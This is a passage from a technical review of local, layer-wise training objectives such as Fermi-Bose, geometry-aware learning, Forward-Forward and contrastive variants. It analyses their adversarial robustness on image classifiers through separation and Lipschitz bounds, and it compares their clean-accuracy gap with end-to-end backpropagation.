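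Performance turns out to depend on two numbers, the mean weight $M$ and the mean squared weight $q$. For an image of class $y$, $z$ is Gaussian with mean $mMy$ and variance $\Delta^2 q$. An $\ell_2$ attack on a single unit always pushes along $w$, and it moves $z$ towards the wrong sign by $\varepsilon\sqrt q$, where $\varepsilon$ is the length of the change multiplied by $\sqrt N$. The formula for robust accuracy then simplifies to

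$$A(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{mc-\varepsilon}{\Delta}\right),\qquad c=\frac{M}{\sqrt q},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $A(0)$ is the clean accuracy. The quantity $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the centres of the two clouds. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes $M$ and $\sqrt q$ equally and leaves both accuracies as they were.

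The target distance $d_F$ is the key parameter because it affects $M$ and $q$. The theory predicts that the distance between the classes and the clean accuracy both rise with $d_F$ and then level off, and that robustness rises sharply within a narrow range of $d_F$. Accuracy depends only on $c$, so a larger target must help by turning the weights towards the line between the classes. This is probably because, with a low target, many different-class pairs are already far enough apart that training doesn't push them further, so the weights' direction depends on fewer data. The theory also predicts that accuracy falls sharply when the share of same-class pairs passes a threshold, which fits the collapse described in the previous section.

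With $m=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, values that Xie and colleagues use, perfect alignment gives a clean accuracy of 97.7% and a robust accuracy of 84.1% at $\varepsilon=0.5$. With $c=0.8$ the figures are 94.5% and 72.6%. At $\varepsilon=1$ even perfect alignment gives a robust accuracy of only 50%, because the attack can move an image from the centre of its cloud to the midpoint between the two clouds.

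In this model, clean accuracy determines robust accuracy, and the two rise together. Any training method that reaches 94.5% clean accuracy with a single unit has 72.6% robust accuracy, with or without a contrastive loss. The model therefore cannot explain why one network would be more robust than another that is equally accurate, which is what needs explaining. Xie and colleagues do not analyse FGSM, but they conjecture that the $\ell_2$ result carries over to it qualitatively.

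### The Hopfield-like mechanism

Ren and colleagues explain geometry-aware learning by analogy with the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory. It stores patterns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. Each state of the network has an energy, and the units update so that the energy falls. Stored patterns are low points of this energy, so a corrupted pattern tends to return to the original. In the analogy, each class has one stored pattern, its prototype.

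To construct the energy, Ren and colleagues add up a layer's representations of 100 training images from each class $\mu$, which gives a vector $S_\mu$. The energy of a representation $h$ in a layer of $N$ units is

$$E(h)=-\frac1N\sum_\mu (S_\mu^\top h)^2.$$

The energy is low when $h$ points in the same direction as one of the class sums. For MNIST test images of the digits 0 and 2, the energies of the two digits overlapped in the first hidden layer and were clearly separated by the third, although the lengths of the hidden vectors differed little.

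The analogy leaves out the part of a Hopfield network that corrects errors. The trained classifier passes an image forward once, and no step lowers the energy or pulls a perturbed representation back to its prototype. If an attack moves the representation most of the way to another class, the readout classifies the shifted representation as it is.

The energy is also a poor measure of how far apart two classes are. If the class sums had equal lengths and were at right angles, roughly as Ren and colleagues observe for the class centres, every prototype would have the same energy despite being far from the others. Classes differ in energy only if their sums differ in length or in their overlap with other sums. When all hidden vectors are about equally long, the most compact class has the longest sum, so the energy gap between the digits 0 and 2 may largely mean that one of them forms a tighter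 cluster. A better test of the mechanism would be to attack the images and track their overlap with each class sum from layer to layer.

### Separation relative to sensitivity

A simple bound gives the robustness that separation can guarantee. Suppose the readout assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype in some hidden layer. The prototypes are at least $D$ apart, and the image's representation is at distance $s$ from its own class's prototype. The layers up to that point have Lipschitz constant $K$, which means they stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $K$.

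An input change $\delta$ moves the representation by at most $K\|\delta\|_2$. Its distance from its own prototype is then at most $s+K\|\delta\|_2$, and its distance from any other is at least $D-s-K\|\delta\|_2$. The classification stays correct as long as the first number is smaller than the second, so every change is harmless if

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{D/2-s}{K}.$$

With $D=10$, $s=1$ and $K=8$, the guaranteed radius is $4/8=0.5$. A $K$ of 8 is easy to reach. A large square matrix of random weights with variance 1/width stretches its most sensitive direction by about 2, so three such layers can stretch a change by up to 8.

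An $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.1 on each of MNIST's 784 pixels can have an $\ell_2$ length of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$, more than five times the radius. The guarantee therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to $0.5/28$, about 0.018. To cover 0.1 with the same separation, $K$ would have to be below 1.43. The separation doesn't guarantee resistance to larger changes, but the network may still resist them, because the bound assumes that the attacker finds the most sensitive direction and that this direction points straight at another class.

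Doubling the weights of a linear layer doubles $D$, $s$ and $K$, so the example becomes $(10-2)/16$, which is still 0.5. A layer can therefore meet a larger target distance by increasing its weights, without becoming more robust. The single-unit theory has the same structure. Before the tanh, the class centres are $2mM$ apart and the sensitivity, in the rescaled units, is $\sqrt q$, so $D/2K$ equals $mc$ in its formula.

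The penalty on large weights forces a Fermi-Bose layer to reach the target distance with small weights, which favours directions in which the classes really differ. The penalty and the target together are a more plausible source of robustness than the target alone. The ratio in geometry-aware learning does not depend on scale, so it does not push the layer towards small weights.

The ratio is also low for this bound, which is positive for a typical image only if $D>2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical distance of an image from its class mean. The previous section showed that the ratio of mean squared distances is about $1+D^2/2\sigma^2$, so it must exceed 3. The network that Ren and colleagues used for their energy analysis has targets of only 1.8, 1.05 and 2.62 in its three layers. A low ratio does not make the classifier fragile, because only the part of an image's offset that points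 towards the other prototype brings it closer to the boundary. If $t$ is the length of that part, the radius is $(D/2-t)/K$. The radius still shrinks as $K$ grows, but $t$ can be far smaller than $s$ when the variation within a class is spread over many directions.

Similar bounds appear for other readouts. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026), which does use adversarial training, guarantees a radius of $\gamma/2L$, where $\gamma$ is the correct class's score minus the next highest score and $L$ measures sensitivity. Wider angles between classes raise the guaranteed margin.

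Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, assign each class its own block of hidden units and penalise activity outside it. They prove that the classifier withstands any perturbation of the hidden features smaller than a certain margin. The guaranteed radius in pixels also depends on the network's sensitivity $K$, the most the features can change per unit change in the pixels. With a margin of 4 in the features, that radius is 0.5 if $K=8$ and 0.005 if $K=800$.

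### Directions absent from the data

Training on clean pairs does little to keep $K$ small. The loss depends on distances between the representations of training images, but an attacker can move an image in directions along which those images hardly vary. Suppose every training image has zero component along some direction $v$ in pixel space. Adding a term to the first layer's weights that responds only to $v$ leaves the hidden representations of these images unchanged. The term can therefore make $K$ arbitrarily large without affecting the Fermi-Bose attraction and repulsion, the geometry-aware ratio or the training accuracy, and only a penalty on the weights would discourage it.

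In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the border are black in every training image. If black is encoded as 0, the weights from these pixels never receive a gradient, because the gradient is proportional to the input. Without a weight penalty, these weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can still change these pixels like any others.

This also weakens another argument from Ren and colleagues, who calculated how the variance of the hidden representations falls from the largest principal component to the smallest. Researchers had found that in the visual cortex of mice, the variance of the $n$th component falls as $n^{-\gamma}$, and an exponent $\gamma$ above 1 typically indicates a smooth code. In the three layers of the trained network, the exponents were 0.94, 1.32 and 0.38 for the leading components and 3.57, 2.38 and 2.11 for the later ones. Ren and colleagues conclude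 that the representation is smooth and therefore robust. But these exponents describe variation among images, and the extra term along $v$ would leave them unchanged too.

Ordinary networks can directly test whether separation is enough. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two convolutional networks end to end on CIFAR-10, continuing long after the networks classified every training image correctly. Networks trained this way show neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer maps all training images of a class to nearly the same point and the ten class means spread out at the widest possible equal angles, about 96 degrees. In the bound, $s$ is therefore almost zero and the angle between classes is as large as it can be.

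PGD with a budget of 8/255 nevertheless reduced accuracy to 0%. The attacked representations moved to the direction of another class's mean rather than scattering. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely changed the arrangement. The attack's $\ell_2$ length is at most 1.74, so if a representation starts at its class mean and crosses the midpoint to another, the network must have stretched the perturbation by a factor of at least $D/3.5$, where $D$ is the distance between the two means.

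Adversarial training produced much the same arrangement but kept attacked images with their own class. TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, produced a robust network without neural collapse. Compact, well-separated classes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, and a plot of well-separated clusters is not evidence of it. These networks learned end to end, and the collapse occurs on training images but not on test images, so the result does not rule out that local training finds a less sensitive arrangement.

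A result from Su and colleagues is more encouraging for layer-wise methods. They classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in an early layer of an ordinary network and got about 40% right. But the attack targeted the network's final output, and an attack on the early-layer classifier itself might have lowered the accuracy further.

Measuring how far attacks move a network's hidden representations is better than looking at clean images, but it can still mislead. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared 45 small MNIST networks trained on one-step attacks with three trained normally. It measured movement relative to each network's own scale, which removes the effect of larger weights. The networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack used in their own training had the largest average movement across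 all the attacks. This is partly because the attacks differed in strength. At the same nominal budget, a normally trained network lost 23 points of accuracy under one attack and 5.5 under another.

Whether a representation moves towards another class matters more than how far it moves. The mismatch between movement and lost accuracy also appears under FGSM, a common attack. At the largest attack budget, one kind of adversarial training reduced movement 55% as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much.

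### What normalisation, saturation and noise might add

Ren and colleagues apply layer normalisation before each tanh. It subtracts the mean of the units' inputs and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten has almost no effect on its output. The network therefore cannot increase distances much just by scaling up its weights. Together with the tanh, normalisation also helps explain why the hidden vectors are about equally long. But it does not limit $K$. If an image produces only a small spread of inputs to the units, normalisation magnifies that spread and any perturbation along with it. Robustness depends on how strongly the layer responds to unused directions compared with the directions in which the images differ.

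Saturation can make a layer less sensitive. The slope of the tanh is 1 at zero but only 0.02 where the output is 0.99, so a saturated unit barely reacts to a small change in its input. To flip its sign, an attacker has to move that input by about 2.6. This protects the unit if the weights are modest. If the unit is saturated because its weights are large, the same change in pixels also moves its input further, so the attacker needs no larger a change to the image than before. The gradients are still tiny, which can cause gradient masking.

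Noise addresses the missing directions. If training includes noisy copies of each image as positive pairs, the layer has to keep the copies close together. For small Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\tau$ per pixel, the average squared movement of the representation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\eta\|_2^2=\tau^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden units with respect to the pixels. This penalises sensitivity in every direction, including those absent from the data, but only on average. If one direction out of 784 has a stretch of 8 and the rest have none, random noise shows a typical stretch of $8/28$, or 0.29. An attacker who follows the gradient meets the full 8.

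### Prototype classifiers with Lipschitz training

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested training that explicitly controls sensitivity. They proved a more general form of the bound above. If a classifier withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$ in the hidden space and the network below it stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, the whole model withstands input changes of size $\varepsilon/L$. For a nearest-prototype readout, $\varepsilon$ is half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and to the nearest correct one.

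For each training image $x$ they draw a noisy neighbour $x'$ and add to the usual cross-entropy the penalty

$$\big[\|h(x)-h(x')\|^2-L^2\|x-x'\|^2\big]_+,$$

which is positive only if the network stretches that pair by more than $L$. They then freeze the network and fit a readout. Training is end to end and has no contrastive loss, so this tests control of sensitivity and not local learning.

On MNIST, the model with the penalty and a prototype readout kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon=0.2$, while every model without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The average $\ell_2$ size of the smallest change that flipped a label, as found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, rose from 1.57 to 2.93, and clean accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-10, that average was 0.194 with and without the penalty, and clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.5%.

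The sampled penalty does not enforce its limit. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded the target of 0.032. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, so the stretch in the worst direction must be at least that large. Weighting the penalty ten times more heavily reduced the average to 0.034 but cut clean accuracy further, to 67%. Khan and colleagues also note that a smaller $L$ draws the prototypes together, so the margin also shrinks and the radius does not simply grow as $1/L$.

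Even without the penalty, the prototype readout resisted FGSM better than a linear readout or a support vector machine on the same frozen network. The comparison is not quite equal, because the attack on the prototype model maximised a different loss. The choice of loss can greatly affect measured robustness. In an earlier experiment, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss under attack, which made the model look much more robust than it was. They used one random restart per attack and did not run AutoAttack.

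### The dimension of a class

Salvatore and colleagues study the unused directions in input space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the samples from the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of their covariance matrix, as $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$. This estimate equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in all directions.

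For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real images of a class it was about 10. Most of what the network confidently calls a cat looks like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set filling so much of the image space must pass close to every image, including images of dogs. In a simplified model, the class is a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of $n$ pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

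$$\frac{n-d}{6}+\max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and only the $n-d$ directions outside the ellipsoid contribute to it. As $d$ rises to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had a lower dimension, as predicted. Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250. CLIP, which is trained with a contrastive loss, had a dimension of about 2,650 on CIFAR-10-sized images, so a contrastive loss alone does not shrink the set.

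If this account is right, local contrastive learning has a problem, because its losses compress the representations of real images but do not limit which unreal images land near the same prototype. However, high dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. A linear boundary divides the space into two halves of full dimension, but if all real images lie far from the boundary, none of them is easy to attack. Salvatore and colleagues accept that dimension alone does not determine distance. Their evidence is a correlation, mostly among adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without either effect causing the other.

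One could apply the same sampling procedure to a Fermi-Bose or geometry-aware network. A low dimension would suggest that local training had changed how the network treats images unlike those it was trained on. But the measurement depends on useful gradients. Salvatore and colleagues left out models with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken much more computation, and heavily saturated tanh layers could cause the same problem.

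## Choosing a local objective and its cost in clean accuracy

The Fermi-Bose and geometry-aware losses are two of many objectives that can train a layer without an error signal from the layers above. Researchers designed most of the others to save memory or imitate the brain, and judged them by clean accuracy. Their results show how much local training lowers clean accuracy, and how strongly the drop depends on the objective.

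### Comparing patches and views without labels

Greedy InfoMax, the method behind Löwe and colleagues' three-block network, applies the InfoNCE loss to patches of an image. Each block uses the patches in the upper rows to predict its own representation of a patch further down. The true patch is the positive, and patches from elsewhere in the batch are the negatives. Each block contains many convolutional layers, so most of the learning still relies on backpropagation.

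LoCo, which Xiong, Ren and Urtasun introduced in 2020, takes two augmented views of one image as a positive pair and the other images in the batch as negatives. Neighbouring blocks share some layers, which learn from both blocks' losses, so the later block's loss partly shapes the earlier block. Mansur and Zylberberg describe both methods as competitive with end-to-end training, but note that both still carry error signals across several layers.

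CLAPP, introduced by Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2021) in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, is much stricter. It gives every layer its own loss and sends no error signal backwards, either between layers or within one. Each layer predicts its response to the next glimpse of a scene, with further glimpses of the same image as positives and glimpses of different images as negatives. A connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, a prediction from other neurons in the layer, and a signal that the whole layer receives.

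### Forward-Forward and its goodness

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) uses labels, but in an unusual way. Each training image enters the network twice, once with its correct label written into the input and once with a wrong one. The first version is the positive and the second the negative, so the method contrasts two image-label combinations rather than two pairs of images. Each layer computes a single number, its goodness, which in the original version is the sum of its squared activations, $G(h)=\sum_i h_i^2$. The layer's loss is

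$$L=-\log\sigma\big(G(h^+)-\theta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\theta-G(h^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the layer's activations for the two versions and $\theta$ is a threshold. The loss is low when the positive's goodness is above the threshold and the negative's is below it. With $\theta=5$ and a goodness of 6 for both, the positive adds 0.31 to the loss and the negative 1.31. No gradient passes between layers.

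A pairwise loss depends on where two images lie relative to each other, and the goodness loss does not. Its gradient at the positive is

$$-2\big[1-\sigma(G(h^+)-\theta)\big]\,h^+,$$

a multiple of $h^+$ itself. Training therefore pushes the positive outwards along its own direction and pulls the negative towards zero. The Fermi-Bose gradient instead points along the difference between two representations. Suppose that a dog labelled "dog" and a cat labelled "cat" both produce the activations $(3,0)$. Each has a goodness of 9 and adds only 0.02 to the goodness loss, but a pairwise loss would penalise the two heavily for being in the same place.

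The layer therefore learns whether an image and a label match, not which class the image belongs to. To classify an image, the developer has to run it through the network once with every possible label, which takes 100 passes for 100 classes, and pick the label with the highest total goodness.

The goodness loss also limits what a layer can pass to the next one. If a layer passed on its activations unchanged, the next layer could copy the goodness instead of learning anything new. Forward-Forward therefore rescales the activations to a fixed length first, which removes the one quantity the loss has trained. Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *HCL-FF*, measured the effect in DeeperForward, a 2025 variant with 17 convolutional layers. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's features before and after rescaling. Its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 76.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 48.4% to 35.5%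 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

SymBa, a 2023 variant, keeps the two labelled versions but drops the threshold. Its loss, $\log\big(1+e^{-\alpha(G(h^+)-G(h^-))}\big)$, depends only on the difference in goodness, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it responds to that difference. If the positive has a goodness of 8 and the negative 6, the original loss with $\theta=5$ is 1.36, nearly all of it because the negative is above the threshold. SymBa's loss with $\alpha=1$ is only 0.13, because the positive already has the higher goodness.

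Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward (2025) needs no labels during this stage. A positive example is an image joined to a copy of itself, and a negative example is an image joined to a different image. Each layer still computes a goodness score, and gradients stay within the layer.

### Putting the contrastive loss back

Contrastive Forward-Forward, a version for vision transformers, replaces goodness with a contrastive loss. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and updates a vector for each patch from layer to layer. *When Does Margin Clamping Affect Training Variance?* (Steier, 2026) gives the full loss. Each layer averages its patch vectors, scales the result to length 1 and applies the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues. A batch contains two augmented views of each image. For each view, all other views from the same class are positives and all views from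 other classes are negatives.

This method is closer to the Fermi-Bose machine than to Hinton's algorithm, because its loss acts on the arrangement of images and its input contains no labels. It is local to one transformer layer, but backpropagation still runs through the sequence of operations within that layer.

HCL-FF, by Yao and colleagues, keeps a form of goodness and adds a supervised contrastive loss. It divides each layer's channels into one group per class and treats a group's average activation as the goodness of that class. A cross-entropy loss compares all the classes at once, though early layers only have to separate broad groups of classes. The contrastive loss acts on the normalised features passed to the next layer. Like geometry-aware learning, HCL-FF therefore trains every layer both to classify images and to arrange them by class.

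The contrastive loss recovered much of the accuracy lost to normalisation. A linear classifier on HCL-FF's last layer was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 both before and after normalisation. In a separate test without the broad groups, adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 88.8% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 63.8% on CIFAR-100.

### The size of the gap

Forward-Forward was at first far less accurate than end-to-end training on CIFAR-10. In the published results that Yao and colleagues collected, Hinton's 2022 version reached 98.7% on MNIST but only 59.0% on CIFAR-10, and SymBa reached 59.1% on CIFAR-10 a year later. HCL-FF now reaches 91.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.0% for an end-to-end network with the same number of parameters. The two are level on MNIST, but the gap widens on harder datasets, to 6.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 15.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200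 classes. MNIST results are therefore almost no evidence of how much accuracy a local method loses.

Published results are hard to compare because they come from different networks and training recipes. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) used many methods to train the same three convolutional networks, with 200 passes through CIFAR-10, no augmentation and three random seeds. The table lists some of the resulting test accuracies in per cent.

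| Method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end backpropagation | 79.3 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| Forward-Forward | 48.0 | 52.3 | 54.1 |
| SymBa | 61.0 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward | 50.0 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Greedy InfoMax, reduced version | – | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Similarity matching at each layer | 73.1 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| Cross-entropy at each layer | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
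| Similarity and cross-entropy | 82.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| AugLocal | 80.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

Similarity matching is the closest method in the table to a Fermi-Bose layer. It trains each layer to represent two images similarly if they share a class and differently otherwise, with no classifier. It is far more accurate than the goodness methods, but at nine layers it is 14 points below end-to-end training, and its accuracy falls slightly as layers are added. Using cross-entropy at each layer instead raises accuracy by about ten points, and combining it with similarity matching is no better than cross-entropy alone. In geometry-aware learning, the classification term may likewise account for most of the clean accuracy.

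This seems to conflict with HCL-FF, where the contrastive loss helped a great deal. It probably helped there because HCL-FF's normalisation removes much of what the classification loss has trained, and the contrastive loss makes up for it. The contrastive loss has less to make up for in a network without this kind of normalisation.

AugLocal matches the clean accuracy of end-to-end training, but it is only loosely local. It trains each layer by backpropagating through a temporary network about as deep as the part of the main network that follows that layer. A nine-layer network therefore needs roughly 36 extra layers during training.

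The low scores at the top of the table should be read with caution. Greedy InfoMax normally works on larger images with much bigger blocks, so its result here is not a fair measure of the original method. Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward has a published accuracy of 80.8% with its own recipe, 27 points above its best score in the table. Wu and colleagues themselves got 73.7% with plain Forward-Forward on another three-layer convolutional network, in a separate experiment with a shorter training run. The goodness methods are clearly sensitive to the recipe, and they are probably better than their scores in the table suggest.

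The best local methods give more consistent results in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues also trained residual networks with 18 to 108 layers, in which each block adds its output to its input. The local methods gave each two-layer block its own loss, based on either cross-entropy or distances to class prototypes, and trained all the blocks at once. End-to-end training beat the best of them by 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 14 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with no real difference on MNIST. The goodness methods reached only 29% to 42% on CIFAR-10, more than 50 points behind.

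For the better local methods, these results do not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the gap widens with depth. With the stronger training recipe, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank from 11.3 points at 18 layers to 7.8 at 108. In the smaller networks in the table, by contrast, cross-entropy at each layer went from 3 points ahead of end-to-end training at three layers to 3 points behind at nine. The difference may arise because a residual network's shortcuts let information bypass blocks that do not use it. Each residual result comes from a single run. The end-to-end networks also used a different optimiser and more regularisation, which may account for part of the gap.

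### Is locality or the objective to blame?

Forward-Forward differs from ordinary training in both its locality and its loss. In *Mono-Forward*, Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025) tried to separate the two by keeping the goodness loss but letting its gradient pass through the whole network, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 50.1%, compared with 58.4% for ordinary backpropagation. In another table, the modified version reaches 53.7%. Locality therefore accounts for 1.5 to 5 points of the roughly 10-point gap.

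Using one wrong label at a time explains only part of the rest. If a layer compares the correct label with every wrong one, the goodness loss becomes an ordinary cross-entropy over the goodness scores:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{G^+}}{e^{G^+}+\sum_{i=1}^{C-1}e^{G_i}},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $G^+$ is the goodness with the correct label and $G_i$ the goodness with the $i$th wrong one. With the gradient still passing through the whole network, this change raised accuracy to 53.3% in one table and 54.0% in the other, about 5 points behind backpropagation. Gong and colleagues went a step further and simply attached a linear classifier to each layer, which removes the need for two versions of the image. They call this Mono-Forward. It is fully local, yet reached 58.3% on CIFAR-10, within a point of backpropagation. In a four-layer convolutional network it was 1.3 points behind on CIFAR-10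 and 7.1 behind on CIFAR-100.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained a 12-layer convolutional network with a goodness loss and varied only how many layers the gradient could pass through. With one-layer blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.0%. It rose to 58.1% with two-layer blocks, 67.6% with three, 72.2% with four and 76.2% with six. When the gradient could pass through all 12 layers, accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 85.7% for end-to-end training with cross-entropy. In this experiment, locality accounts for about 26 points of the 33-point gap between one-layer blocks and end-to-end cross-entropy training.

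The two results are compatible if the accuracy lost to local training accumulates across layers, since one network had two hidden layers and the other had 12. The number of local losses and optimisers also changed with the number of blocks, so the 26 points can't be attributed only to how far the gradient travels. In practice, putting a few layers in each block recovers much of the lost accuracy.

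### Two explanations for the gap

Wu and colleagues propose two reasons why Forward-Forward falls behind. The first is that all layers train at once, so whenever one layer changes, the layers above receive different inputs and have to adjust again. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the average loss falls quickly until it is within some distance of its minimum, but they cannot guarantee that it falls further. In a toy problem with two Gaussian clouds, the loss leveled off above the minimum.

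The Fermi-Bose and geometry-aware procedures avoid this problem by freezing each layer before training the next. But freezing does not seem to help accuracy much. In the same benchmark, training one layer at a time with cross-entropy scored about 78% at every depth, while training all layers at once, each with its own cross-entropy loss, scored about 82.5%. Other details of the two recipes may differ, but moving inputs are unlikely to be the main reason accuracy drops with local cross-entropy training.

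The second reason is that the representations of different images become too alike in deeper layers. Under the assumptions of Wu and colleagues, the similarity between every pair of images approaches 1 as depth increases, so the layers lose the ability to distinguish images. Because the goodness gradient for an image is a multiple of that image's representation, the error signals also become alike, and further training only adjusts the same few directions. Backpropagation can correct this because images that need different outputs produce different error signals.

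Wu and colleagues count the distinct directions in the error signals with the same formula that Salvatore and colleagues use for the dimension of a class. In the 12-layer experiment, the count was 2.2 with single-layer blocks, 8.0 with one large block and 31.7 with ordinary backpropagation. Wu and colleagues also changed the weight updates directly, spreading each one evenly over its directions without changing its overall size. This raised the accuracy of a three-layer Forward-Forward network from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points below backpropagation.

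The low diversity of error signals is therefore part of the problem. The proof is less secure, because it assumes that every layer's weights are independent draws from the same distribution, which describes an untrained network better than a trained one. It also applies less directly to contrastive losses. A pairwise loss penalises a layer for making all images alike, whereas a goodness loss can be low even when every correctly labelled image has the same representation.

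### How much width can make up for

Training without labels makes the gap larger, according to *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* (2026). But the gap is not inevitable. For deep networks without nonlinearities, the paper identifies conditions under which Forward-Forward or CLAPP makes exactly the same weight update as end-to-end training.

A simpler remedy is to make the layers wider. Mansur and Zylberberg trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without labels, either end to end for 1,000 passes through the data or one layer at a time, with 250 passes per layer. Most of their experiments used the Barlow Twins loss, which uses no negatives. It makes each feature agree across two views of an image and keeps different features uncorrelated. They classified each test image by a vote among its 200 nearest training images. The table shows their results in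 per cent, with parameter counts calculated from the number of channels.

| Width | Parameters | End-to-end | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.39 million | 67.7 | 63.6 |
| 2× | 1.6 million | 72.1 | 67.7 |
| 4× | 6.2 million | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| 8× | 25 million | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 16× | 99 million | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| 32× | 396 million | 75.4 | 78.3 |

Up to the 16× network, training one layer at a time needs about twice the width, and so roughly four times as many parameters, to match end-to-end training. The local network outperforms the end-to-end one only at 32×, where it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest network in the table.

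Part of that advantage arises because the end-to-end network's accuracy fell after peaking at 77.4% about a quarter of the way through training. With a decaying learning rate, it finished at 77.1%, still a point below the local method. Mansur and Zylberberg chose their settings to suit end-to-end training, so the comparison does not favour the local method.

With SimCLR, a contrastive loss that uses negatives, the gap narrowed from 2.3 points at the base width to 0.3 at 32×. An eight-layer network showed a similar trend with Barlow Twins. Making it 16 times wider raised accuracy by 12 points with local training but by only 0.1 with end-to-end training.

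None of these networks used labels, and all were much less accurate than the best supervised ones. The results make it plausible that wider layers would help a Fermi-Bose or geometry-aware network, but they don't show how much. A supervised layer may need less extra width, because the labels indicate which differences between images it can safely discard.

### Differences between runs

Small details of a local loss can make its results less repeatable. Some implementations of Contrastive Forward-Forward add a margin to the similarity of every positive pair and cap the total at 1. With a margin of 0.4, a pair with similarity 0.7 counts as a perfect match, so the loss stops pulling the pair together. Steier compared this with subtracting the margin from the log-probability, which only adds a constant to the loss and so doesn't affect training.

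Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.5% both with and without the cap, over 14 runs of each. The standard deviation was 1.0 points with the cap and 0.4 without it, a 5.9-fold difference in variance. By the end of training, the cap affected 61% of positive pairs in the first layer, and the gradient there was a quarter as large as it was without the cap. Steier suggests that different runs lose different parts of the gradient and so become less alike.

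The effect did not carry over to other datasets. The capped version varied less on CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and small images of clothing, although only the clothing result was statistically significant. When Steier altered the house-number images so heavily that accuracy fell to about 25%, the capped version had 17 times the variance, partly because some runs failed to learn. Even the CIFAR-10 result was only borderline significant in a test that relies less on the data being normally distributed.

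The experiment is more useful as a warning against relying on single runs. On CIFAR-10, reducing the standard error of the average to 0.3 points would take about 11 runs with the cap and two without. Wu and colleagues treat differences below 2 points in their residual networks as noise, so their results reliably show a gap to end-to-end training but don't reliably rank the local methods. The Fermi-Bose loss also stops acting on pairs of images from different classes once they are farther apart than the target distance. A comparison of target distances therefore needs several seeds per setting.

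### Which objective to choose

If clean accuracy matters most, end-to-end training is still the safest choice on anything harder than MNIST. Anyone who wants local training should give each layer or block a cross-entropy loss and let gradients pass through a few layers at a time. A contrastive term is worth adding if the network normalises its features between layers, and perhaps if there are many classes. HCL-FF is the strongest example of this combination, but it took 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with heavy augmentation, and it needs more channels as the number of classes grows.

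If memory matters most, the builder should train one layer or block at a time and keep the temporary classifiers small. Gong and colleagues used at least 58% less memory than backpropagation on MLP-Mixers, image networks built from fully connected layers. On a set of tissue images, Mono-Forward used 31% as much memory as backpropagation and was slightly more accurate.

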